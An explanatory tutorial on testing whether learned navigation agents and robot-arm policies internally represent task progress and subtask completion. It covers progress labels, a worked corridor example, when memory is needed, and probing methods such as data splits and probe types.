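# How to test whether learned navigation agents represent task progress and subtask completion

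## Navigation agents, their internal states and the question of progress

A navigation agent is a program that moves a real or simulated robot through a space by using sensor data to choose each movement. For several decades, engineers built these programs from hand-designed parts that mapped the space, located the robot on the map and planned a path. Engineers could check how far the robot had come along its path by printing the relevant variable. A learned agent is a neural network and has no such variable, since the numbers it computes to turn camera images into movements are unlabeled.

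Researchers therefore ask whether those numbers record progress, meaning how far the agent is through the task and which parts it has finished. Competing definitions of progress are based on distance, time or completed parts. The same question arises for robot arms with learned controllers, and some of the most direct tests come from research on them.

### The tasks

The simplest task is to reach a coordinate. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) calls this PointGoal navigation, usually shortened to PointNav. In the version used in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), the agent starts in a building it has never seen, with a camera and an accurate GPS and compass, and receives the goal as a distance and an angle. It can turn left or right by 30 degrees, move forward by 0.25 metres, or issue STOP. It succeeds if it issues STOP within 0.2 metres of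 the goal and within 200 steps. PointNav agents often receive the remaining distance as an input at every step, so finding that distance inside the network would not be surprising.

In object navigation (ObjectNav), the agent must find an object of a given category, such as "refrigerator" or "keys", without being given its coordinates. To search well, it must have learned in training what these objects look like and where people keep them. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) describes a success zone around the object, made up of the positions from which a STOP action counts as success.

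In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), the agent receives a written route instead of a goal. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give the example "go towards the kitchen, and stop near the sink" in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*. Longer routes name a series of landmarks, and the agent has to work out at each moment which clause applies. But the basic success criterion requires only that the agent's final position be within a set distance of the target, so a high success rate does not by itself show that the agent kept track of its place in the text.

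Some tasks have several subtasks, which are parts of the task with their own completion conditions. In MultiON, a benchmark described in the survey *Deep Learning for Embodied Vision Navigation* (2021), the agent looks for several objects in one episode and issues a FOUND action at each target. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) presents household errands in simulated rooms, such as rinsing a mug and placing it in the coffee maker. An expert needs about 50 actions for one errand, alternating between walking and picking up, opening or slicing objects. The task often fixes the order of the subtasks. For example, an agent that has to deliver a slice of potato must find a knife first.

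In all of these tasks the agent must declare that it has finished. Some early experiments ended the episode and scored a success as soon as the agent came close enough to the goal. Anderson and colleagues recommended against this, because an agent could reach the goal by chance without registering that it had arrived, and they asked for a dedicated DONE action. A sense of progress is useful for deciding when to take this action, but a correct stop does not prove that the agent has one, since it may stop beside a sink simply because the sink fills its view.

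### From camera image to action

*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) studies a simple agent design for both PointNav and ObjectNav. One network turns the camera image into a list of numbers, and another layer does the same for the goal. Both lists go into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that also receives its own output from the previous step. The GRU produces a new list of 512 numbers, its hidden state, which a final layer converts into a probability for each possible action. The agent acts, the simulator returns a new image, and the process repeats.

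The hidden state is this agent's only memory. Anything it retains from ten steps ago has to survive ten rewritings of the same 512 numbers. The ALFRED agent of Shridhar and colleagues has a similar core, a recurrent network of the type called LSTM, and two lines of notation describe its update:

uₜ = [vₜ; x̂ₜ; aₜ₋₁]

hₜ = LSTM(uₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here vₜ is the current image, x̂ₜ the instruction, aₜ₋₁ the previous action and hₜ the hidden state; the brackets join the three lists end to end. The agent picks its next action from hₜ and uₜ together. It gives the words of the instruction different weights, which it computes from the previous hidden state, hₜ₋₁, so the hidden state also determines which words count most at the next step. If the network holds a record of what it has done so far, one place it could use that record is in setting these weights.

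Many newer agents read a stored history instead. *VLingNav* (2026) presents a model that can search for objects, follow a moving target and find a place shown in a picture. It defines the agent as aₜ = π(I, O₁:ₜ), where the policy π (the rule that leads from inputs to actions) takes the instruction I and every camera image from the first step to the present one. The network that computes the policy is typically a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. It processes the whole input at once and uses attention, a learned weighting, to set how much each item contributes to the result. *Verify then Steer* (Hou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines route followers of this kind. In these agents, a pretrained vision-language model receives the instruction, the current view and a sequence of past views, and writes a short plan such as "turn right 15 degrees", which software converts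 into movements.

Robot arms now often run on a closely related kind of policy, the vision-language-action model (VLA), which builds on a pretrained vision-language model and turns images and an instruction into actions. Many VLAs act on the present view or a short window. Zhang and An (2026) explain why that can fail in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*. Suppose a robot has to lift a cube three times and then press a button. The table looks almost identical after one lift and after two, so the robot cannot tell from the present view how many lifts remain. The policies they study therefore keep a memory of 32 frames, sampled evenly over the episode and each stamped with its time step.

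A recurrent agent can keep a record of its progress in its hidden state and update it, whereas a transformer that stores only past frames has to recompute its progress at every step from the frames it still has. An experimenter who wants to alter the agent's memory will therefore overwrite the hidden state in a recurrent agent and swap or delete stored frames in a transformer.

### Training by reward and training by imitation

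In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from positive and negative rewards that its designers set, such as a bonus for stopping at the goal and a small penalty for each step. The training algorithm makes an action more likely if more reward than expected followed it. This takes a lot of practice. Dwivedi and colleagues trained their agents for 300 million steps. Besides choosing an action, their ObjectNav agents output a value, which is an estimate of the reward still to come. This estimate should rise as the agent nears its goal, so training it could lead the agent to represent something that resembles progress. But an estimate of the distance left would help predict the reward just as well as a record of what the agent has done.

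Imitation learning uses no rewards and instead trains the network to match an expert's action at each step of a demonstration. The ALFRED demonstrations come from a planner with perfect knowledge of the room, while the agent has only its camera, so it must often infer from a partial view what the planner already knew. Imitation favours any cue that predicts the next action, as Zhang and An point out, and when demonstrators work at an even pace, elapsed time (the number of steps since the episode began) is such a cue. An agent that learns by reward wanders and doubles back during training, so elapsed time should match its progress less often. This difference between the two methods is not strict. Hou and colleagues describe route followers trained with added off-route trajectories, through imitation or reinforcement learning, to teach recovery from mistakes.

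Neither method requires the agent to keep a record of its progress. Shridhar and colleagues trained one version of their agent to report progress through an extra output, but without such an addition, a record can arise only as a by-product of learning to act.

### Activations, probes and interventions

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally at a given step. They differ from the network's weights, which are learned during training and then normally stay fixed from one episode to the next. In a recurrent agent, the hidden state is the part of the activations that passes to the next step.

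A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the activations of a trained, frozen agent. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard setup, in which the original model f maps inputs to outputs and the probe g maps f's intermediate activations to the chosen quantity. Simulators suit this method well because they hold the exact position of the agent and of every object, which provides labels for training the probe. If the probe predicts the quantity well on episodes not used in its training, the quantity is decodable.

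An intervention is a deliberate change to the agent's activations or memory, made to see whether its behaviour changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two common forms in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Erasure removes the component of the activations that the probe relies on. Patching copies that component from one run into another, for instance from a run where the agent has fetched a key into one where it has not.

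### Decodable, tracked, used

Suppose an agent must fetch a key, open a door and walk to the end of the hallway behind it. If a probe can predict from the agent's activations how many of these subtasks are done, and can do so on new episodes, then progress is decodable. But this doesn't tell us why the activations contain that information. The agent always sees the hallway last, so the probe might need only an encoding of the current view. A count of steps might also be enough. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a probe for grammatical category may succeed because the activations encode which word is present.

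Saying that the agent tracks progress is a stronger claim, because it means the decoded value follows the subtasks themselves. The value should rise when the agent picks up the key and stay level while the agent stands still. It should also differ between two moments when the agent's location, view and elapsed time are the same but it has completed different subtasks.

An agent uses its internal record of progress if its actions depend on that record. If they do, erasing the information that it has the key should make the agent go back to look for one. A high probe score does not show that the agent uses the record, because activations may include leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses, as Barez and colleagues note. According to Belinkov, early probing researchers largely assumed that models used the information their probes found.

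These claims do not quite form a hierarchy in which use implies the others. An agent that always stops after a fixed number of steps is using its step count, and intervening on that count will change when it stops, but the agent does not track progress. Evidence of use therefore has to be combined with evidence about what the agent is using.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions for robot arms. A quantity is weakly decodable if a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations) predicts it on new data of the same kind. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, stays correct after the researchers change the inputs that the quantity depends on. In the paper's example, a probe predicts the height of the object named in the instruction. If the instruction changes from the red mug to the blue bowl,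 the probe should then predict the bowl's height. A quantity is steerable if pushing the activations along the probe's direction makes the policy act as it would on the changed input.

Strong decodability is close to tracking only if the researchers vary the right thing. A probe's output can change correctly with a new instruction and still track elapsed time. Steerability is a stricter requirement than use because it requires one particular edit to work, so a failed edit does not rule out use. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes decoding a quantity from controlling it, and links control to how the policy converts its activations into actions, which a probe alone does not measure. Other negative results call for similar caution. According to Barez and colleagues, a low probe score may only mean that the probe is too simple, and behaviour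 that survives an erasure may rely on a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network.

### Why the answer matters

Long tasks often go wrong when an agent moves from one subtask to the next. *ProLoop* (2026), a study of robots that plan long tasks, calls a move to the next subgoal premature if it comes before the current one is complete, delayed if it comes at a later step, and missed if it never comes. Hou and colleagues illustrate a premature stop with a route that ends "Wait outside the house". The agent takes a wrong turn at an ambiguous couch, mistakes the rooms it then passes through for the ones in the instruction, and stops while still indoors. The opposite error is to repeat work, as when a robot that should make three pick-ups makes a fourth.

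Such errors are hard to explain from behavior alone. An agent that stops too soon may have no record of its subtasks, a record that only tracks elapsed time, or an accurate record that it doesn't use when choosing actions. More memory might help in the first case, but it would not help in the third, where the agent already has the right information.

Most of these policies output only movements, so a person supervising a robot that is standing in a corridor cannot tell whether it has finished or is lost. *Learning and Verifying Progress* (2026) notes that a stop signal does not guarantee a completed subtask, and uses a separate verifier to check the subtask before the agent moves on. Other researchers train separate vision-language models to estimate progress from the camera images. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that the policy already processes those images, so a probe on its activations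 might provide the estimate with little extra computation.

This kind of monitor can work even if the agent does not use the record. Barez and colleagues consider probes a reasonable tool for detection even when nobody has shown that the information affects behaviour. But the probe must track progress itself, because one that had only learned to follow elapsed time would keep indicating steady progress for a robot stuck against a closed door.

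## What counts as progress, and when an agent needs to remember it

Before training a probe, a researcher has to choose what number it should predict at each step. Labels based on time, distance and completed subtasks mostly agree when the agent walks straight to its goal, but they differ when it must first walk away from the goal, as in the following small task.

A corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts at cell 5 and moves one cell left or right at each step. It must touch a switch by entering cell 0, then reach cell 10. Reaching cell 10 before touching the switch does not count. The fastest route takes 15 steps, 5 to the switch and 10 more to the far end. On this route the agent is in cell 5 twice, at the start and again at step 10.

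The table shows seven labels along this route. t is the number of steps so far, T the length of the episode, dₜ the distance to the final goal, Lₜ the length of the shortest route that would still complete the task, and cₜ the number of subtasks done out of C. In the last row, n is the number of steps left. That row uses a discount factor γ of 0.9, which makes distant rewards count for less.

| Label | Formula | Start, cell 5 | Switch, cell 0 | Cell 5 again | Goal, cell 10 |
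|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | t | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Normalised time | t/T | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Distance progress | 1 − dₜ/d₀ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of shortest path covered | 1 − Lₜ/L₀ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Share of subtasks done | cₜ/C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Flag per subtask (switch, goal) | yes or no | no, no | yes, no | yes, no | yes, yes |
| Discounted value | γⁿ | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1 |

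The agent wastes no steps here, so normalised time equals the share of the path covered. A dataset of only flawless runs therefore can't show which of the two a network has learned.

### Elapsed time and normalised time

An agent can track elapsed time with only a counter. Normalised time is elapsed time divided by the episode's length, T, so it runs from 0 to 1 in every episode. A researcher can compute it only after the episode ends, when T is known. To represent normalised time during the episode, an agent would have to predict how long the episode will last.

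Shridhar and colleagues used normalised time as one of two progress labels for their ALFRED agent. An extra output layer takes the hidden state hₜ and the current inputs uₜ and computes

pₜ = σ(Wₚ[hₜ; uₜ])

where Wₚ is a set of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training reduces the squared difference between pₜ and t/T.

Suppose the corridor agent stands still for five steps before it sets off, so that the episode lasts 20 steps. Normalised time is already 0.25 at the end of the pause. It is 0.5 at the switch instead of 0.33, and 0.75 on the return to cell 5 instead of 0.67. The pause therefore changes the time label of every later moment before the goal, even though the agent then walks exactly as before. It does not change the completion labels. The share of subtasks done stays at 0 during the pause, becomes 1/2 at the switch and is still 1/2 back at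 cell 5. Researchers can therefore use pauses to test what a probe has learned.

*UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robot demonstrations in general. It assumes that each state has a true progress value p, which can't be observed directly, and treats t/T as a noisy measurement of p. Within an episode, t/T rises even when work is undone, as in the paper's example of a robot that smooths a garment before its grip slips and the wrinkles return. Across episodes, the same garment state gets different t/T labels because human operators work at different speeds and pause for different lengths of time.

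The error is most serious for anyone who wants to know whether a particular action helped. Over any stretch of H steps, normalised time rises by

(t + H)/T − t/T = H/T

which is the same for every stretch of the episode. A good fold and a slip therefore get equal credit.

Zhao and colleagues correct the labels by finding similar images in other episodes and averaging their values of normalised time (t/T). In 150 episodes of cloth folding, the corrected label fell noticeably over windows of about 1.7 seconds at 13.4% of frames, whereas normalised time can only rise. Yet the two had an overall correlation of 0.98. Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because the method never moves a label by more than 0.3. Even so, the figures suggest that a probe could score very well against normalised time and still be wrong about many of the moments when a task goes backwards. Zhao and colleagues had no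 true progress labels to check their correction against, so the 13.4% is an estimate.

Their correction also depends on similar images meaning similar progress. That is reasonable for cloth, whose shape shows how much folding remains, but it would fail next to the switch in the corridor. The agent passes cell 1 at step 4 and again at step 6, with normalised times of 0.27 and 0.40. If the two views are the same, the method could average these time labels, even though the agent touched the switch between the two visits.

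Progress estimators can also track elapsed time instead of progress without any training on such labels. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked a general-purpose vision-language model to estimate the percentage of a task completed in each frame of a robot video. When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising estimates regardless of how well the robot was doing. Shuffling the frames produced more useful estimates because it forced the model to judge each frame by its content.

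### Distance to the goal

Distance progress, 1 − dₜ/d₀, compares the remaining distance to the goal, dₜ, with the distance at the start, d₀. It is 0 at the start, approaches 1 near the goal and becomes negative if the agent is farther away than when it began. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation*, trained a route-following agent on a label of this kind. They set the label to 1 once the distance fell below 3, in line with the benchmark's rule that a stop within 3 metres of the goal is a success.

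Pauses don't affect this label, and it falls when an agent walks the wrong way. But it also falls when the agent follows a correct route that first leads away from the goal. In the corridor, it drops to −1, its lowest value, at the switch, just as the agent finishes its first subtask. An agent that skips the switch and walks straight to cell 10 gets a perfect 1 after five steps, even though it has failed the task.

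The choice of label can also affect behaviour. In one mode, the agent built by Ma, Lu and colleagues returns to its previous position whenever its progress estimate falls, then tries the next most likely direction. Under this rule, the corridor agent would turn around after its first correct step if it had a perfectly accurate estimate of distance progress.

The share of the shortest path covered, 1 − Lₜ/L₀, avoids the problem because Lₜ includes the trip to the switch. At the start, L₀ is 15. An agent that has gone straight to cell 10 still has to walk 10 cells to the switch and 10 back, so Lₜ is 20 and the label is −0.33. However, this measure requires computing the shortest route through all the remaining subtasks at every step. A planner can do this in a simulator, but for a real robot folding laundry there is usually no such route to measure.

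### Subtasks done

Completion labels depend on what the agent has achieved. The second label in ALFRED is cₜ/C, the number of subgoals finished so far divided by the total number in the task. ALFRED's planner supplies the subgoals, such as walking to an object, picking it up and heating it. Shridhar and colleagues trained an extra output to predict this label, as they did for normalised time.

In *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that progress labels should be based on steps done rather than execution time, where a step is a subtask such as picking up a cup, not a single movement. They reason that steps differ in both duration and contribution, so a critical step may be short and a long one may add little. In the corridor, normalised time assigns a third of the progress to touching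 the switch and two thirds to reaching the end, because the second walk is twice as long.

Their own label for R²VLM, a model that estimates progress from video, still uses time within each step. If k of n steps are complete, and the current step runs from time tₛ to time tₑ, then

p = 100 · [k/n + (1/n) · (t − tₛ)/(tₑ − tₛ)]

When the corridor agent returns to cell 5, it has completed one of two subtasks and is halfway through the other, so p is 75%. Normalised time would be 67% and the share of subtasks done 50%. If the agent pauses for five time steps at the start, p is already 25% when it begins to move, because the pause counts as part of the first subtask. Once the agent has touched the switch, the pause no longer affects p. Timing therefore still affects p, but only within the current subtask.

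As evidence for their approach, Zhang and colleagues trained the ALFRED agent to predict R²VLM's estimates. In rooms it had seen during training, the agent completed 3.4% of tasks, compared with 2.1% for an agent trained on normalised time and 2.4% for one with no progress label. The test has 820 instructions, so the difference between using R²VLM's estimates and normalised time is about eleven tasks. The two lower figures come from the original ALFRED study, not new training runs. In that study, agents trained only on normalised time and agents trained only on subgoals both scored 2.1% on this test. The argument against time-based labels is convincing, but these results support it only weakly.

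The share of subtasks done has its own weakness, because it depends on how someone has divided up the task. If "return to cell 5" counted as a subtask, the corridor agent would be at 2/3 instead of 1/2 on its return. ALFRED's tasks average 7.5 subgoals but only 2.55 goal conditions, which are facts that must hold at the end, such as a potato slice being hot. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new subgoals for one of the environments in *AgentBoard*, a benchmark for language-model agents, because the existing ones were too sparse and unevenly weighted to reflect what the agents had done.

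A share also leaves out which subtasks are done. If an agent has to collect a key and a lamp in either order, the share is 1/2 after it finds either one, but what it should do next depends on which one it found. A yes/no flag for each subtask keeps this information. The flags are also easier to probe for separately, and their sum is cₜ.

Progress labels also differ in whether they fall when the agent undoes its work. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents that operate apps, for example by moving one alarm and switching off the others. It defines progress as the share of acceptance checks that the current state passes, so a mistaken change can lower the label. AgentBoard instead records the highest share reached so far. Suppose the task required the corridor switch to be on, and a second touch turned it off again. Progress would return to 0 under the ProCredit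 definition but stay at 1/2 under AgentBoard's. The running maximum is sensible for grading how far an agent ever got, but an agent deciding where to go next needs the current state, because it has to go back and touch the switch again.

### The value of a state

Many reward-trained agents already have an output that resembles a progress label: the value, which a part of the agent called the critic estimates. Discounting multiplies each future reward by γ once for every step until it arrives. Suppose the corridor agent receives a single reward of 1, on reaching cell 10 after touching the switch. With n steps to go, the value is then

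V = γⁿ

or γⁿ⁻¹ under the common convention that leaves the very next reward undiscounted. Every correct step removes one factor of γ, so the value grows by the same percentage each time. With γ at 0.9, it rises from 0.21 at the start to 0.35 at the switch and 0.59 on the return to cell 5. The formula also works in reverse, since n = log V / log γ. A critic that estimates the value accurately has, in effect, estimated the number of steps left.

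Some researchers train the critic directly on the number of remaining steps. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) built a robot-arm policy with a separate critic that predicts the negative of the number of steps left until success, divided by the task's maximum length. Its output ranges from −1 to 0, where 0 is success. They describe the critic as evaluating progress, and in their examples its output drops when the robot makes a mistake. If the maximum length in the corridor were 15, this critic should output −1 at the start, −0.67 at the switch, −0.33 back at cell 5 and 0 at the goal. Adding 1 to these outputs gives exactly the share of the shortest path covered. Ma, Hejna and colleagues also treat progress estimation as equivalent to learning a value for certain choices of reward, and Shridhar and colleagues compare their progress outputs to a value function.

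Value still differs from progress because it depends on the number of steps remaining rather than the share of the task completed. With γ at 0.9, value is 0.59 halfway through a 10-step walk but 0.005 halfway through a 100-step walk. Value also depends on how well the agent behaves. If an agent succeeds only half the time from some position, its value there is roughly half of γⁿ, so a low value may mean that the goal is far away or that failure is likely. If the agent usually pauses before setting off, the critic should also learn a lower value for the start.

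The reward scheme matters even more, so one has to know what rewards a critic was predicting before treating its output as a sign of progress. With a single final reward of 1 and no discount, an agent that always succeeds has a value of 1 at every step, regardless of progress. ProCredit gives a reward whenever progress increases and does not discount, so the return from a given moment is the final reward plus a constant times the remaining progress. If the corridor agent received 0.5 for each subtask and nothing else, its value would fall as progress rose, from 1 at the start to 0.5 after the switch and 0 at the end.

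### When memory is necessary

Suppose the corridor agent observes only the number of its cell. An agent without memory chooses its action from this observation alone, so its policy is a function a = π(o). The observation is 5 both at the start, when the correct action is to go left, and on the return, when the correct action is to go right. Since π(5) can have only one value, the agent must choose the wrong action on one of these visits.

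Either choice leads to failure. If the agent goes right at cell 5, it reaches the far end without touching the switch. If it goes left in cells 1 to 5, it touches the switch, steps back to cell 1, turns left again and moves between cells 0 and 1 forever.

Random choices don't solve the problem. Let p be the probability of going left in a given cell. The fastest route requires the agent to go left once and right once in each of cells 1 to 5. The chance of making both choices correctly in one cell is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. For all five cells, the chance is at most (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. The agent might still finish eventually by wandering.

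More generally, an agent needs memory to act correctly if two moments in the task give it the same observation and no single action is right at both. In the corridor, one yes/no flag recording whether the agent has touched the switch is enough. The agent does not need to know what fraction of the path it has covered or how many steps are left.

The flag can also be outside the agent. If a light above the switch is visible from every cell, the observations at the two visits differ, and the agent can go left while the light is off and right while it is on. Success on this version would not be evidence of memory. If the light is visible only from cell 0, the agent needs memory again as soon as it leaves that cell.

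A task can also require memory without requiring a memory of progress. In the original corridor, an agent could count its steps and follow the rule "go left for five steps, then right". This agent would fail if something held it in place for the first five steps, because it would then walk straight to the far end. The previous action can also substitute for a memory of progress. If the corridor agent receives its last action as an input, as the ALFRED agent does, it could start to the left, keep going in the same direction and turn around at cell 0. A forward-facing camera would also show different views on the way out and on the way back. To show that an agent remembers its subtasks, an experimenter has to rule out each of these cues.

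Household and robot tasks contain situations that look alike but require different actions. Shridhar and colleagues point out that the moment just before an agent puts an object in the microwave looks much like the moment just after it has taken the object out. They saw agents heat the same egg several times, which they attribute to a failure to track changes in state.

*PACE* (2026) studies a real robot that moves blocks and repeatedly passes through the same region during one task. The study distinguishes failures in which the robot performs the behaviour of the wrong stage from those in which it chooses the wrong colour or grasps badly. It attributes most of its improvement to fewer wrong-stage failures, and most of that gain to an added memory. This fits the corridor argument well, though the comparison has only 30 trials per method.

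A critic without memory has the same difficulty at cell 5, since it receives one observation that should have two values. On the scale used by Amin and colleagues, with a maximum of 15 steps, the correct values are −1 and −0.33. If both visits are equally common in the training data, the average is −0.67, which would be correct if the agent were at the switch instead of cell 5. Amin and colleagues treat the current observation as a full description of the state, which they acknowledge in a footnote is "not true in general". Their critic outputs probabilities for 201 possible values, so it could represent both possibilities, but they take the mean. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) describes this problem for progress estimators, whose average can fall between two plausible stages.

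A critic may need memory where the policy does not. Suppose an agent has to walk three laps around a ring and then leave through a door. Halfway around, it should keep walking on every lap, so its action there doesn't depend on the lap count. But the number of steps left does depend on the lap count, so a critic needs the count to predict it. If the critic and the policy share a recurrent network, training the critic favors representing the count all the way around the ring. A probe could then find the count even where the agent's action doesn't depend on it.

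## Reading progress from activations

To look for a lap count, or any other record of progress, a researcher freezes the agent's weights and runs it through many episodes in a simulator. At each step t, the researcher saves the agent's activations, hₜ, and computes a label, yₜ, from the simulator's record of the world. The label might be a flag that changes from 0 to 1 when the agent picks up a key. The researcher then trains a probe to predict yₜ from hₜ on some of the episodes and scores it on the others, which ideally take place in different buildings.

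The activations and the label must describe the same moment. An agent usually computes its activations hₜ from the image at step t, then chooses an action. If that action picks up the key, the first image to show the result arrives at step t + 1. If the researcher sets the label to 1 at step t, even a perfect probe will seem to detect the pickup one step late.

### Whose episodes to record

Training a probe requires examples of mistakes, and a skilled agent choosing its own route makes few of them. Dwivedi and colleagues found that good navigators varied little in their routes, rarely collided with anything and seldom revisited a place. They therefore recorded a person who explored the rooms thoroughly, and who bumped into things and doubled back on purpose. They forced eight networks, four trained and four untrained, to follow these same routes, so differences in probe scores could not come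 from differences in the routes.

Episodes with mistakes are especially useful for testing progress, because on a flawless run almost every progress label rises with time. Failed episodes are useful for the same reason, though some designs have to leave them out. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), a second agent starts with the first agent's final memory and tries to repeat or reverse its trip. If the first agent never arrived, there is no completed trip to repeat or reverse, so the evaluation excludes the 50 failures among 1,008 episodes. A progress study that excluded failures would lose the episodes in which much time passes and little gets done.

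When a person or a script chooses the route, the agent sees the results of actions it would not have chosen and may reach situations it never met in training. A low probe score could then be due to the unfamiliar situation, even if the agent normally keeps a record of progress. A person who only explores may also complete no subtasks. A milder option is to let a competent driver act but replace some actions at random, as *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) did to make imperfect demonstrations. Researchers can also record both the agent's own runs and forced ones, and report the scores separately.

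### Splitting by episode and by building

A move of 0.25 metres barely changes the camera image, so neighbouring steps have nearly identical activations and labels. If a researcher pools all steps and randomly assigns 80% to training and 20% to testing, a test step in the middle of an episode has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. The probe can then score well by matching each test step to its neighbour and repeating that neighbour's label.

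Normalised time makes this leak worse, because a probe that can identify an episode from its carpet or goal can learn the episode's final length from the training steps.

*Frozen in a Frame* (2026), a study of networks that predict how a scene will develop, describes this error in its early work. Splitting by frame gave an R² of about 0.86 for velocity, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The researchers attributed that score purely to leakage between adjacent frames and switched to splitting by episode. A split by single steps can still support a narrower claim. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) trained a linear probe for position on 16,000 randomly chosen steps and tested it on another 4,000. The paper presents the result as evidence that position can be decoded from those observations, and explicitly not as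 a measure of generalisation to new episodes.

Splitting each episode in time is not much better. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) trained probes for an agent's past and future positions on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the last 25%. This split separates few neighbouring timesteps, but the probe has still trained on part of every test episode. It would also work poorly for progress probes, because normalised time would range from 0 to 0.75 in training and from 0.75 to 1 in testing, and the flag for the last subtask might be 0 throughout the training data.

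Even new episodes can share walls, furniture and lighting with the training set. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) measured the effect of this kind of overlap on a network that separates surface colour from lighting in images. The network scored 17.65 decibels when the test frames came from a random split, 17.28 when they came from a later part of the same scenes, and 16.16 on new scenes. Most of the inflation disappeared only when whole scenes were held out, which for a navigation agent means holding out whole buildings.

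Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) used this stricter test in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, training linear probes on an agent's hidden state in one set of buildings and scoring them in buildings unseen during training. The probes predicted the robot's position up to 20 steps ahead, or about six seconds, with an average error of 0.77 metres.

Counting steps also makes a study's evidence look stronger than it is. Dwivedi and colleagues trained their probes on 28,000 samples from only 59 episodes. One remedy is to rotate the test set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, divides its questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four, so every question is tested with a probe that wasn't trained on its activations.

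Researchers also have to choose settings for the probe, such as how strongly to penalise large weights. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) sets this penalty using a further split within the training data, so the test data play no part. Bhardwaj and colleagues hold out whole episodes, but they keep the version of the probe with the lowest error on those episodes and report that same error, which makes the score slightly too favourable.

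### Types of probe

For a continuous label such as the share of the path covered, the simplest probe is a weighted sum of the activations:

ŷₜ = w · hₜ + b

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which helps keep the probe from memorising its training data. Bhardwaj and colleagues minimise the absolute error instead, which reduces the influence of a few very bad predictions. Either way, a linear probe assumes that progress corresponds to one direction in the activations, and that equal amounts of progress move the activations equally far along it.

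For a completion flag fₜ, a logistic probe turns the weighted sum into a probability:

pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

Training the probe minimises −[fₜ log pₜ + (1 − fₜ) log(1 − pₜ)], summed over all steps, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. The language-model study with five groups of questions first puts all activations on the same scale, so that the penalty on the weights affects them equally. It also balances the two classes in training to keep the probe from favouring the more common answer. With one such probe per subtask, each flag can have its own direction.

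The number of subtasks done, cₜ, has an order but not necessarily equal spacing. An ordinal probe uses one weighted sum and a series of increasing thresholds, θ₀ < θ₁ < … < θ_C₋₁, where C is the total number of subtasks:

P(cₜ > k) = σ(w · hₜ − θₖ)

Suppose there are two subtasks, the thresholds are 0 and 3, and the weighted sum is 1. The probability that more than zero subtasks are complete is σ(1) = 0.73, and the probability that more than one is complete is σ(−2) = 0.12. The probe assigns 27% to none, 61% to one and 12% to two, so the expected count is 0.85. This probe allows some subtasks to move the activations farther than others, but assumes that every subtask moves them in the same direction. If the agent can fetch a key and a lamp in either order, and stores the two facts in different directions, a separate flag for each subtask is the better choice.

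*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divides progress into ordered ranges and trains a linear probe to predict the right one. It then estimates progress as the average of the ranges, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Because each range has its own weights, the activations need not represent progress along a single straight line. But the training loss ignores the order of the ranges, which is used only in the final averaging.

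A small neural network can detect combinations that a weighted sum cannot. In its simplest form it computes

ŷₜ = W₂ φ(W₁hₜ + b₁) + b₂

where φ is a nonlinear function. The corridor task shows what this adds. On the fastest route, the number of steps left is 10 + x when the agent is in cell x heading left for the switch, and 10 − x when it is heading right for the goal. If the activations contain only the cell and the heading, no weighted sum of the two gives the right number everywhere, because the heading decides whether to add or subtract x. A small network can learn the rule. Its success would show that the activations contain enough information to calculate the steps left, but the agent itself may never do the calculation.

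Researchers sometimes vary the size of a probe to check whether it is computing the answer itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes with one, two and four layers to decode the future actions of a language model moving through a grid. The paper argues that larger probes should consistently do better if the probes are working out the route themselves, but the two-layer probe generally beat the four-layer one. This is only partly reassuring, because larger probes can also do worse by overfitting. The two-layer probe also reached 66% on the next action, compared with 51% for the one-layer probe, so some of the result did depend on the probe's own computation.

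Dwivedi and colleagues used boosted trees on recurrent navigators. This method adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The trees split on the values of single units, such as whether unit 10 is above 0.3, so they work best when single units carry the information. If information about progress is spread thinly over all 512 units, a linear probe may find it more easily. Flexible probes of any kind can also fit meaningless labels, so they need control tasks.

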